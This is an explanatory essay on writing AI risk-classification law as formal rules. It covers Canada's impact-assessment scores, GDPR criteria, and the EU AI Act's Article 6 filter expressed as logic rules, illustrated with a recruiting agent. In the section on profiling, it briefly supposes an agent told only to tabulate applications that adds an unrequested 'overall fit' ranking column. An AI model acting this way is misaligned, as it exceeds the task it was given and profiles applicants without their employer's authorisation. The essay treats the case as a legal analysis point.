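Level I allows decisions without direct human involvement, but the Secretariat planned to review all candidates whatever their results and to let them choose an in-person assessment instead. The EU's Annex III classifies a tool by its purpose, while the Canadian total also reflects how the department has set up the project, so a carefully run hiring tool can fall into the lowest class.

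A score also means little without the edition of the questionnaire that produced it, so a program needs to store both. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a project that prioritises recalculations of benefit claims show a score of 27 at Level II, while those for a similar project show a score of 30 at Level I. The projects probably used different editions, since 27 would be only 21 per cent of 126. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) describes how the scoring has changed over the years.

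### Judgement in the answers

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes some questions that a department answers with plain facts, such as whether the system uses personal information, who collected the training data and what security classification the input has. For other questions, the department has to rate the decision's impact on rights and freedoms; on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; on health; and on economic interests. Each rating uses a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact".

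Suppose a department used the recruiting agent to fill a payroll clerk job. An applicant it wrongly rejects loses a salary, perhaps only until she finds another job. Her loss could reasonably count as moderate or high. Whether it is "likely reversible" depends on whether reversing it means getting that job or any job.

A yes-or-no predicate such as `serious_effects` has one blurred boundary and a four-step rating has three, so in that sense the questionnaire is vaguer than the legal phrase. But each doubtful rating changes the total by only a few points, which affects the risk level only when the total is close to a cutoff. Errors may also cancel out, since an assessor who is too strict on one question may be too lenient on another. They will not cancel out if the assessor has a reason to lean one way, which is a real possibility because departments assess their own systems. As some protection,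 the questionnaire has fields where departments explain their ratings, and departments must publish the final results.

The instruction for missing facts is harder to defend. If the answer to a question is unknown, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the option with the lowest score. A few questions, such as the one on bias in the training data, offer "unsure" as an answer, but on the others an unknown risk is scored as if it were absent. A constraint written for an agent would normally do the opposite and block the action until the fact was known.

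### Counting criteria

European data protection authorities use a simpler calculation. The GDPR requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to result in a high risk to people, a separate test from the AI Act's high-risk class. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of these authorities, published guidelines (WP248) with nine criteria for identifying such processing. Processing that meets two of them usually needs an assessment.

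| Criterion | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring of people | Whether sorting applications by post already evaluates the applicants |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | How serious an effect has to be |
| Systematic monitoring | How regular or organised the observation has to be |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Whether a gap in a CV counts if it hints at an illness |
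| Large scale | How many people or records are enough, since the guidelines give factors but no number |
| Matching or combining datasets | Whether people could reasonably have expected the combination |
| Vulnerable people | How unequal the relationship has to be |
| Innovative technology | When a technology stops being new |
| Processing that itself keeps people from a right, service or contract | Whether a low rank keeps an applicant from a job or only makes the job less likely |

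Every row contains a vague term, but the result depends on how many criteria are met, so a company often doesn't have to settle every term. A recruiting agent that ranks applicants and automatically rejects the lowest-ranked meets the criteria on evaluation and automated decisions. Those two are enough, so the company doesn't have to decide whether 600 applications are "large scale".

However, the criteria overlap. An automatic rejection arguably meets the last one too, so a single feature of the agent can count twice. The threshold of two is also not strict. Under the guidelines, one criterion can be enough in some cases, and a company that meets two may still conclude that the risk is not high if it documents its reasons. A program that counts criteria can't judge whether those reasons are good.

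### What standards supply

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk almost as a formula, combining the probability of harm with its severity. The recruiting agent's class depends mainly on Annex III, but risk still matters for the filter, which exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, and for the risk management that the Act requires of high-risk systems. The definition gives no threshold, though a programmer might hope to find one in a technical standard.

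The main general standards let the organisation that uses them decide which risks matter. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. If a company's only objective is to fill a vacancy by Friday, wrongly rejecting an applicant hardly counts as a risk. The organisation also sets its own criteria for the risks it will accept. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same process to AI. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society, but the organisation decides which uses are sensitive enough for closer review.

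The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is closer to the AI Act because it measures risk by combining an event's probability with the magnitude of its consequences. It does not set a tolerable level of risk. A company that follows any of these documents would still have to choose the numerical risk threshold at which its agent stops.

The harmonised European standards, most of which are overdue, will have more legal weight, because a company that follows them can presume it meets the requirements they cover. Even a full set would not settle whether the recruiting agent is high-risk, because the standards cover requirements for systems already classified as high-risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) reports that neither the Commission's impact assessment for the Act nor its later guidelines contain a specific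 method for calculating risk.

### Probability, severity and their combination

The probability of harm depends on which event is measured. If the recruiting agent wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand, the probability of harm is 0.1 per cent for any one application. Across 600 applications, the probability of at least one wrongful rejection is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent, if the errors are independent. A provider that wants a low risk rating will prefer the first figure.

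If the company checks 600 rejections and finds no error, the observed frequency is zero, so the calculated risk is zero however severe the harm would be. A cautious assessor could instead use the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is about 0.5 per cent. Gasiola and colleagues warn that using the simple frequency gives providers an incentive to collect little data. They call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking" and recommend estimates under several interpretations of probability.

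The most familiar way to combine probability with severity is expected risk, which multiplies the two for each possible harm E and adds up the results:

```
expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)
```

This formula can give a low total for a catastrophic harm that is very unlikely. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act is instead "severity-first", meaning that a legislator or assessor looks at severity and considers probability only for uses that are severe enough. With some exceptions, the Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places, and it does not first require an estimate of how often harm would follow. Gasiola and colleagues see the same order when Annex III lists severe uses and the filter then releases some systems that pose little risk.

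That interpretation fits the structure of the Act well. The paper adds a balancing step that also counts the benefits of a system's purpose and the drawbacks of regulating it, which makes the calculation harder. A program would need values, in comparable units, for an employer's freedom to do business and an applicant's privacy.

### Whether harm to rights fits on a scale

Critics of quantification doubt that such units exist. A lost salary can be measured in money, but discrimination, surveillance and the loss of a fair hearing do not obviously share a unit with it or with each other. The Commission similarly held in its impact assessment for the AI Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money.

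Courts do attach sums to some violations. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred to a third country. Such awards are weak evidence that violations can be weighed against gains, because damages compensate someone after a violation. The award does not mean that a company may transfer data unlawfully whenever it gains more than €400.

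Gasiola and colleagues prefer an ordinal scale, which ranks harms without measuring the distance between them. Judges can agree that one interference is worse than another without agreeing on a numerical value for either. When a court decides that data protection outweighs the freedom to conduct a business in a particular case, it ranks the two interests, and an observer might infer from many such decisions how courts weigh them.

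An ordering of harms is not enough to compare expected risk, though. Suppose one system has a 30 per cent chance of a medium harm and another has a 15 per cent chance of a high harm. If medium counts as 2 and high as 3, the systems score 0.60 and 0.45, so the first is riskier. If high counts as 10 instead, the second scores 1.50 and is riskier. Both sets of numbers put high above medium, so the ordering gives no basis for choosing between them.

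Assigning points to "moderate" and "high" in Canada's questionnaire requires this choice. Because the points are added together, a good result in one area can offset a bad one in another. A system with all 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would have 31 per cent of the maximum, which is Level II. In practice it would also gain points for its data and the type of decision, but it would need more than 30 of these to reach Level III. Yet the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive describes Level IV decisions as having very high impacts that are often irreversible and perpetual. The score can therefore give a different level from the description, and under the directive the score determines the duties.

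The objection is therefore strong against adding and multiplying, but much weaker against thresholds. A severity-first rule could set a separate cutoff for each right and hold back any action that crosses one, without anyone having to decide how much salary a loss of privacy is worth. Somebody would still have to decide when an interference with privacy is severe.

A scoring system fixes which duties follow from a set of answers, but people still need judgement to answer the questions. Unlike a plain yes or no, a score also lets a company see how much the result depends on that judgement. Software can change each doubtful answer by one step, recompute the total and report whether the risk level changes. If it does, a second person should assess the system before anyone relies on the result. In the Canadian hiring pilot, a difference of one mitigation point would have been enough to trigger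 that review.

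## The EU definition written as a formal rule

The EU's definition of a high-risk system uses conditions rather than a points score. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system with a purpose listed in Annex III is high-risk unless it qualifies for an exemption called the filter. A system that profiles people can never use the filter. The rule therefore contains an exception to an exception, which programmers have known how to write down since at least the 1980s.

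### Languages for writing statutes

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues translated a large part of Britain's 1981 nationality law into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Under one rule, a person born in the UK after the Act took effect is a citizen if a parent is a citizen or is settled there. Given facts about a person and their parents, the program could apply a series of such rules to determine whether that person was British. The Act leaves phrases such as "good character" open, so the user had to decide whether they applied.

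Prolog treats a condition as false when it cannot prove it, a principle called *negation as failure*. This suits the British Nationality Act's rule on foundlings, under which a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent unless somebody shows otherwise. It can give bad results where the law requires proof, as in parts of Article 6 of the EU AI Act.

Later languages deal with exceptions more directly. In *defeasible deontic logic*, which Guido Governatori and others developed, a programmer writes the general rule and the exception separately and states which one prevails. The logic also has symbols for obligation and permission, so it can express what the provider of a high-risk system must do as well as whether the system is high-risk. In Catala, a language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented in 2021, programmers write each piece of code beside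 the legal article it implements, so that a lawyer and a programmer can check the two together. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko found a bug in the official software when they used Catala to encode France's rules on family benefits.

These languages express how conditions connect. Programmers can define the terms inside the conditions with an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that specifies how terms relate, for instance that every job applicant is a natural person.

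### Five concepts for Annex III

*To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2023) presents a vocabulary of this kind for Annex III of the draft Act. It describes the entries as combinations of five concepts: the domain, the system's purpose, its capability, the deployer (the organisation that uses it) and the subject (the person it is used on). The examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines, published three years later, fit this scheme fairly well.

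| Concept | The recruiting agent | A case in the draft where the concept makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Employment | Emotion recognition is banned at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and high-risk elsewhere |
| Purpose | Analysing applications and evaluating candidates | A border gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport only verifies her identity, but one that also searches a criminal database identifies people |
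| Capability | Extracting, sorting and ranking text | Following a red scarf on camera uses no biometric data, while recognising the wearer's gait does |
| Deployer | An employer | An accounting firm that looks for money laundering to meet its own legal duties is not acting for the police |
| Subject | Job applicants | A credit check on a company falls outside the entry on natural persons, even if it also assesses the owner who backs the company's loan |

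With these concepts, a program can test whether a system has a listed purpose by comparing five stored values with each entry. A person still has to choose the values. For example, if a company uses software to suggest which employees should join a new project, they have to decide whether the purpose is recruitment, managing staff or neither.

The five concepts describe what a system is for and whom it affects. The filter needs separate predicates because it depends on the role the system plays in reaching a decision.

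### The rule and its symbols

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, which gives the text of the article, a listed system can use the filter if it meets any one of four conditions:

- A: it is intended to perform a narrow procedural task.
- B: it is intended to improve the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- C: it is intended to detect patterns in decisions, or departures from earlier patterns, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
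- D: it is intended to prepare for an assessment relevant to one of the uses in Annex III.

The draft guidelines add that a system loses the exemption if it belongs to a larger system that materially influences a decision about an individual. Together with the rule on profiling, this gives three lines:

```
HighRisk(s)  ←  AnnexIII(s) ∧ ¬Filter(s)
HighRisk(s)  ←  AnnexIII(s) ∧ Profiling(s)
Filter(s)    ←  (A(s) ∨ B(s) ∨ C(s) ∨ D(s)) ∧ ¬PartOfLarger(s)
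```

Here, s is the system under assessment. The arrow again means "holds if", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". `PartOfLarger(s)` is true if s belongs to a larger system of the kind just described. There are two rules for `HighRisk`, and a system is high-risk if it satisfies either of them.

For a system with a listed purpose, only one combination of answers leads out of the high-risk class.

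| Meets one of A to D | Part of an influential larger system | Profiles people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | High-risk |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | High-risk |
| Yes | No | Yes | High-risk |
| Yes | No | No | Not high-risk |

The rule leaves out AI in regulated products such as lifts. Article 6(1) covers these systems, and the filter does not apply to them. The rule also doesn't establish whether anyone may use a system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) point out that a system can appear among the examples and still be unlawful under other legislation. A program therefore needs separate predicates for "not high-risk" and "permitted".

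### Missing answers

Negation as failure makes the three lines treat missing answers unevenly. If the provider has not shown that any of the four conditions holds, the program cannot prove `Filter(s)` and classifies the system as high-risk. This is the right result because the European Commission expects the provider to demonstrate that a condition applies.

However, if nobody has recorded whether the system profiles people, the program cannot prove `Profiling(s)` and the second rule has no effect. The same happens with `PartOfLarger(s)`. A provider could then show that condition A holds, leave the other two answers blank and get the exemption. The blanks would help the provider, much as unknown answers lower the score in Canada's questionnaire.

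The draft does not allow this for profiling, because the provider's written assessment should explain why the system does not profile anyone. A more faithful rule would ask for positive proof on both points:

```
Filter(s)  ←  (A(s) ∨ B(s) ∨ C(s) ∨ D(s))
              ∧ ShownSeparate(s)
              ∧ ShownNoProfiling(s)
```

The separate line on profiling is now redundant as long as the records are true, though keeping it makes the program easier to compare with the Act.

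The written assessment follows the formal rule almost line by line. It should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why that purpose falls under Annex III, which of the four conditions applies and why, and why there is no profiling. It has no separate entry for the larger system, but a company could easily add one.

The provider must also register an exempted system in an EU database. The European Union's July 2026 amendments simplified the registration form but kept the duty. The European Commission encourages companies that buy such systems to check the entry, which their software could do automatically. However, the entry reflects only the provider's own assessment. A national authority can overturn that assessment, and the provider faces fines if it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules.

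### Which version of the rule

The Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it released the draft on 19 May. In late November, Legal 500 reported that there was still no final version, so there is no adopted text to compare with the draft. The July amendments added three paragraphs to Article 6, all about safety components and other product rules, and did not change the filter.

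Under Article 6, the Commission can change the conditions without a new act of parliament. It may add or modify conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if the evidence shows this is necessary to protect people. No such change may reduce the overall level of protection. A programmer should therefore store A to D as a dated list and keep the old versions, because an auditor may want to know which conditions applied when a provider made its assessment.

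### Procedural and preparatory tasks

For condition A, the fullest example in the European Commission's draft is software for visa files. It scans each file, converts documents into text for indexing, sorts items into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. It qualifies for the filter as long as it does not hide documents, rank them by merit, label any as "useful" or "less useful", or suggest next steps. Software that detects incomplete forms so they can be returned to the applicant could also qualify.

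A programmer could turn most of this into a list of allowed and forbidden operations. Exact duplicates are easy to detect because a program only has to compare two files, but near-duplicates are harder. If an applicant submits two bank statements for the same month that differ in one figure, the second may be a correction or a forgery. Software that picks one for the officer to read is making a judgement about the evidence.

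Condition D covers work done before an assessment begins, such as indexing, searching and linking documents. It overlaps with condition A, because a procedural task under condition A can take place before or during the assessment. In the draft's example, a system gives the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines to an official who handles benefit claims. The system qualifies because it supplies general information and doesn't analyse the claim. A system that recommends an outcome for a particular claim doesn't qualify, even if the official is free to ignore the recommendation.

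The Commission also considers a task's "proximity to the final human decision". Proximity is a matter of degree, and the draft gives no way to measure it. Software that finds the law on forklift licences is far from the decision to reject an applicant. It is much closer if it highlights the sentence saying that licences expire after five years and shows it next to a licence issued six years ago, although it has still only searched and linked.

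A provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring a person to approve its output, although the Commission accepts that human involvement can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory. A predicate called `human_in_the_loop` would therefore be a poor substitute for either condition.

### Work that a human has already done

Part of condition B is unusually easy to encode. A human must have completed an activity and produced a result before the system improves it, so a program can check the order by comparing two times in a log. If the recruiter saved her decision at 10:14 and the agent opened it at 10:20, the order is right.

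The word "improve" is the difficult one. The European Commission notes that the legislature chose it instead of "review", and reads it as excluding any change to the rights, protection, or legal or economic position of the people affected. Software that corrects the grammar in a recruiter's rejection letter would qualify. If it also replaces "we will not consider further applications" with "we hope you will apply again", the letter is friendlier, but the applicant's position may have changed.

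Systems that point out errors or contradictions in finished work can also qualify. The agent could tell the recruiter that she had written "no licence" about an applicant whose file contains a licence. She would then decide whether to change her rejection. If the agent replaced the rejection with an invitation to interview, it would have provided a different result and gone beyond condition B.

Condition C gives the system a larger role. It may compare a human assessment with earlier ones, and a human may rely on that comparison to change the assessment. The draft sets three limits: the human assessment must be complete before the comparison, the system may only compare it with past decisions, and any change must come from a proper human review that also considers the original evidence. The system must not derive criteria from past decisions and apply them to produce a new assessment.

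The draft's example of a permitted tool looks for unusual patterns in eligibility checks that public officials have completed. It reports them for quality control, without proposing outcomes in live cases or evaluating the officials. Software can verify most of these restrictions from the tool's inputs and outputs. It is harder to verify that the review afterwards was "meaningful and comprehensive", as the Commission requires, if the log records only how long someone spent on the file and that they clicked "confirm".

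### The profiling test

Profiling removes the exemption even if a system meets all four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and the European Commission divides it into three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of a natural person. Every AI system involves automated processing. Establishing whether the data is personal can take some work, but the answer is often clear, as with a CV. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether the system aims to evaluate personal aspects of a person.

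Evaluation must involve a prediction, assessment or judgement about a person. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because a company might only want to count how many applicants are under thirty. If it groups them by age to predict who will stay longest in the job, the same grouping is profiling. A program cannot distinguish the two from the columns in a table, so it also needs a record of the purpose.

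In the draft's customs example, a system estimates whether goods break import rules from information about the goods and the traders involved, including the goods' description, route, transport and payment method. The Commission does not count this as profiling because the system evaluates consignments rather than people. That distinction works well for a container from a large company, but less well for a sole trader whose goods get a high score because of how she usually pays, since the score then also reflects her reliability.

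Another example shows that the profiled person need not be the one whom the decision affects. A system detects departures from an employer's usual recruitment patterns before recruitment is finished, and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The Commission accepts that the system could meet condition C, but the filter is unavailable because the system profiles the recruiters. A programmer who had checked only for profiling of applicants would have exempted it. The predicate has to cover anyone:

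```
Profiling(s)  ←  ∃p Profiles(s, p)
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", so the line is true if the system profiles at least one person p.

The profiling rule is hard to reconcile with one of the Act's own examples. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a system that detects inconsistencies in a teacher's grading as an example of condition C. But profiling includes evaluating a person's performance at work, and a report that one teacher's grades are erratic is hard to separate from an evaluation of her work. The recital and the profiling rule are compatible if the system reports on grades and draws no conclusion about the teacher, although in a school with only one physics teacher, people who read a report on physics grades will draw that conclusion themselves.

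The four conditions refer to what a system "is intended to" do, while the profiling rule applies where the system "performs" profiling. In its draft, the Commission asks whether the system is intended to evaluate people, which makes intention part of the profiling rule too. Software with fixed functions usually does what it is intended to do, so the difference in wording matters more for agents. An agent instructed only to tabulate applications might add an "overall fit" column to help the recruiter. Under the Act's wording, the agent has then performed profiling, whatever its provider intended.

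### Material influence

Article 6(3) opens with a general statement that a listed system is not high-risk where it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A reader could take this as a separate test, which a system has to pass in addition to meeting one of the four conditions that follow.

The European Commission rejects that reading in paragraph 88 of the draft. Meeting one condition is enough, and nobody has to assess separately whether the system poses a significant risk. A visa sorter that meets condition A therefore keeps its exemption even though a leak of its files could do serious harm. If a listed system meets none of the conditions, its provider cannot get it out of the high-risk class by proving that it is harmless.

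The same paragraph then asks readers to interpret the conditions narrowly and in the light of the requirement that the system should not materially influence the outcome. Material influence is thus no separate test, but it helps to decide whether each condition holds. Leaving aside the larger system, a programmer could write this in two ways:

```
(1)  Filter(s)  ←  A(s) ∨ B(s) ∨ C(s) ∨ D(s)
(2)  Filter(s)  ←  (A(s) ∨ B(s) ∨ C(s) ∨ D(s)) ∧ ¬MaterialInfluence(s)
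```

The first version follows the Commission's position that there is no separate test. Influence is then judged as part of the four predicates, where two assessors may judge it differently without noticing. The second version makes influence an explicit condition, which is closer to how the examples work. The law firm Freshfields likewise finds that across the draft's examples, AI is high-risk where it materially influences decisions about individuals.

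Version (2) misstates condition C, though. Suppose a tool shows a benefits official that she refused a claim very similar to forty she had approved. She reviews the file properly and approves the claim. The tool has changed the outcome, which condition C allows, but version (2) would withdraw the tool's exemption. Redefining material influence would not easily fix this, because Recital 53 describes it as an effect on the substance of decision-making, "whether human or automated".

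It seems better to apply the influence test to conditions A, B and D, and to let C rely on its own safeguard of proper human review:

```
Filter(s)  ←  (A(s) ∨ B(s) ∨ D(s)) ∧ ¬MaterialInfluence(s)
Filter(s)  ←  C(s)
```

This reading departs from the wording of paragraph 88, which applies the influence requirement to all the conditions, but it keeps condition C from being redundant. If the final guidelines leave the paragraph unchanged, a court may eventually have to decide which reading is right.

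None of the versions specifies how much influence is material, a question that influence tests in other laws also raise. In the forklift licence example, the extraction tool is only meant to copy dates, so its intended task is procedural, but the applicant can lose the job if the tool misreads a date. An occasional error probably does not end the exemption, because condition A concerns the intended task. A provider that knows its tool misreads one licence in fifty would have more trouble meeting condition D, because under recital 53 the possible impact of preparatory work on the later assessment should be very low.

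### The recruiting agent, action by action

Applied to the recruiting agent's actions one at a time, the draft's tests give different results.

| Action, if a separate system did it | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data into a table | Exempt under A, perhaps also D | It turns unstructured data into structured data, one of the examples in recital 53 |
| Sorting applications by post | Exempt under A | It resembles sorting school applications by the grade applied for, which the draft accepts |
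| Ranking the applicants | High-risk | Ranking goes beyond A, evaluating individual cases goes beyond D, and predicting who would do the job well is profiling |
| Rejecting everyone below a certain rank | High-risk | It turns the ranking into a decision |
| Sending a rejection that a recruiter has decided on | Probably exempt under A, if Annex III covers it at all | It delivers the result of a human decision |

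The second row holds only if the applicants named the post they wanted. If the agent reads a general application and decides the applicant would suit the warehouse better than payroll, it is evaluating her abilities, and the sorting becomes profiling.

The ranking fails to qualify for the exemption on several independent grounds, so its classification does not depend on any one borderline term. The profiling rule would still apply even if "narrow procedural task" were read generously. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) also lists automated candidate ranking and CV review among the typical high-risk uses. Extraction and sorting are exempt on much narrower grounds, and a small change in what they do could end their exemption.

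In practice, the company uses one agent for all of these steps. The draft treats linked components that serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so the ranking makes the whole agent high-risk, including the extraction. The company can't exempt the first two steps from the high-risk requirements.

It could redesign the agent to only extract data, sort applications by post and send letters that a recruiter has approved, while the recruiter reads all 600 applications and decides. The agent's remaining tasks would be procedural or preparatory, and none would profile anyone. This differs from adding a human to approve the ranking, because the agent would no longer evaluate applicants.

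The redesigned agent has a good claim to the exemption, but the recruiter may stop opening the applications after a day or two and decide from the table alone. The choice of columns would then shape the decision. For example, if the table had a column for years of experience but none for references, the recruiter would be likely to compare applicants on experience and overlook their references. This would weaken the claim, because in paragraph 76 the European Commission withholds the exemption from functions that "structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case".

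### Agents built from separate parts

The company probably bought a document tool from one provider and a language model from another and connected them with its own instructions, rather than writing the extraction software itself. The definition of `PartOfLarger(s)` must then specify which of these parts belong to the larger system, and the draft contains more than one answer.

The rule on linked components, including agents, comes from paragraph 75 and applies when their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. Paragraph 90 denies the exemption to a component in the same situation, but also to one that belongs to "complex interconnected systems", and it gives agents as the example. Read literally, this second ground requires no influence on anyone. Written as rules, with w for the larger system, the two readings are:

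```
narrow:  PartOfLarger(s)  ←  ∃w (Part(s, w) ∧ MaterialInfluence(w))
wide:    PartOfLarger(s)  ←  ∃w (Part(s, w) ∧ (MaterialInfluence(w) ∨ Agentic(w)))
```

Under the wide reading, any listed system loses its exemption when it becomes part of an agent. The redesigned recruiting agent would be high-risk because it is an agent, even though none of its tasks evaluates an applicant. The narrow reading fits the rest of the draft better, since paragraph 76 still allows the exemption for some procedural functions linked to a high-risk system.

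Paragraph 90 also refers back to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons. The passage on agents is paragraph 75, so the reference probably dates from an earlier numbering. A lawyer would quickly notice this, but a program that followed cross-references automatically would apply the wrong test.

Even on the narrow reading, a program needs two entries, one for the document tool as a product and one for the agent that a customer builds with it. The provider sells the tool for turning papers into tables and may never learn that a customer has connected it to a ranking model. The customer's choice does not change the provider's intended purpose, so the product should stay outside the high-risk class. But the extraction step inside the customer's agent is still part of a high-risk system.

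The duties attached to the second entry will often fall on the employer, because an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs can become a provider, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns. The law firm Gowling WLG advises companies to assess multi-agent systems from end to end and to treat responsibility as covering the whole system.

An end-to-end assessment needs to establish where the system ends. The recruiting agent might send an application written in Portuguese to a general translation service. The draft excludes functions that are genuinely separable, were put into service independently, and do not contribute to a high-risk purpose. The service meets the first two requirements but fails the third because it translated this application, even though only one applicant in 600 needed it. It is sensible to include the translation step in the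 agent's assessment without classifying the translation product itself as high-risk, because a mistranslated qualification could affect the ranking as much as a misread date.

### What s refers to after a change

All these rules assume that it is clear which system s is. But providers retrain their models and rewrite their instructions, and customers add tools. Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the Act depends on repeated judgements about whether a system is still the same one. He distinguishes identity over time, such as whether last year's agent and today's are the same system, from identity at a single time, such as whether two customers have the same system.

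His first example is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full new assessment.

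In the second example, a vendor offers two face-recognition systems for different airports. Both use the same open-source models and have passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs much more. The authorities consider them the same system and don't want to pay the higher price.

Ferrario proposes to compare a system's function, its trustworthiness profile and its trustworthiness level. The profile is the set of requirements the system must meet to count as working properly, for example on accuracy, fairness and explanations. The level measures how well the system meets them at a given time. A system remains the same if all three remain the same. By this standard, the hospital's software probably became a new system, because the new constraints and explanations altered its profile, unless the provider had planned for those changes.

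The proposal makes some changes to the recruiting agent easy to judge. Adding a ranking to an agent that only extracted and sorted gives it a new function. Replacing its language model with a newer one doesn't change the function or the requirements, so whether the system counts as new depends on the level. If the level must be exactly the same, a drop in accuracy from 94.1 to 94.0 per cent creates a new system, which is too strict. If small differences don't count, the company has to choose a tolerance.

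If a tolerance allows each monthly update to lower accuracy by up to half a point, the agent could be six points worse after a year without any single update exceeding the limit. The company can avoid this by comparing every version with the one it originally assessed, rather than with the previous month's. This also fits Ferrario's account of the Act, in which the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) sets the baseline.

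The Act's own test for whether an updated system is still the same system is "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A provider can list the changes it foresees, and a program can check an update against the list. A system that uses the filter has no such assessment. The closest substitute is the provider's written explanation of why the filter applies, so an update that makes any sentence of it untrue should reopen the question of whether the filter still applies.

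Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act that an auditor could use to decide whether two stand-alone high-risk systems are the same system at a given time. This question has since become more important in practice because, according to the recitals to the July 2026 amendments, if one unit of a high-risk system is lawfully on the market before the new rules apply, other units of the same "type and model" can share its grace period as long as the design stays unchanged.

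The phrase "type and model" suits lifts, which leave the factory with a model number. It suits an office assistant much less well when one customer has instructed it to rank applicants and another uses it to write sales letters. The two copies may have identical weights, but by Ferrario's criterion they are different systems because their functions differ. Under the recital, the outcome depends on the design, but the recital does not mention whether a customer's instructions are part of the design.

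The classification has to take the instructions into account, since changing them can turn an exempt agent into a high-risk one without any change to the model. A company could therefore let s stand for a recorded combination of model version, instructions, connected tools and stated purpose, and run the rule again whenever any of them changes. Even correcting a typo in the instructions would trigger a new run. Each run takes almost no computation, but somebody who understands the agent still has to confirm that the old answers hold.

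## How much machine influence makes a decision count

Article 22 of the GDPR has the most strictly worded influence test, since it covers only decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. Colorado's test is the loosest and can cover an output that was one factor among several. The California and New York City tests fall between these two.

### "Solely" and the SCHUFA case

European authorities decided early on that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. The literal reading of "solely" that they rejected would be easy to encode, because a program would only have to check whether any human took part, even with a single click. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, require meaningful oversight by somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took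 a similar view in a case about Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role was much more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, an estimate of how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. The agency explained its method only in outline, treating the details as a trade secret, and argued that it supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

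The court found that this argument would leave a gap in the law. If only the refusal of the loan counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give an explanation, and the lender usually could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

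The judgment does not define "draws strongly", but the words "almost all" suggest that a program could count how often people depart from the machine's output. A bank can approve as many good applicants as it likes, so a very low rate of departures is evidence that it relies on that output. In recruitment, the rate can be just as low when the recruiter pays no attention to the machine. Suppose 300 people apply for the single warehouse post and the recruiter ignores the agent's ranking completely. She still has to reject 299 of them, including at least 269 of the 270 ranked below thirtieth, so she appears to follow the agent in at least 99.6 per cent of those 270 cases.

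SCHUFA and the lender were also separate organisations, and much of the court's reasoning depended on that. An employer that runs its own ranking agent has the information about both the rank and the rejection, so the gap does not arise in the same way. A court might still treat the rank as the decision if the recruiter hardly ever looks beyond it. That argument is easier to make if the employer buys the ranking from a vendor that keeps its method secret.

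In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would change when these decisions are allowed much more than how much machine influence brings a decision under Article 22.

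### What the reviewer knows, does and can change

Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) reports that, under California's regulations, technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

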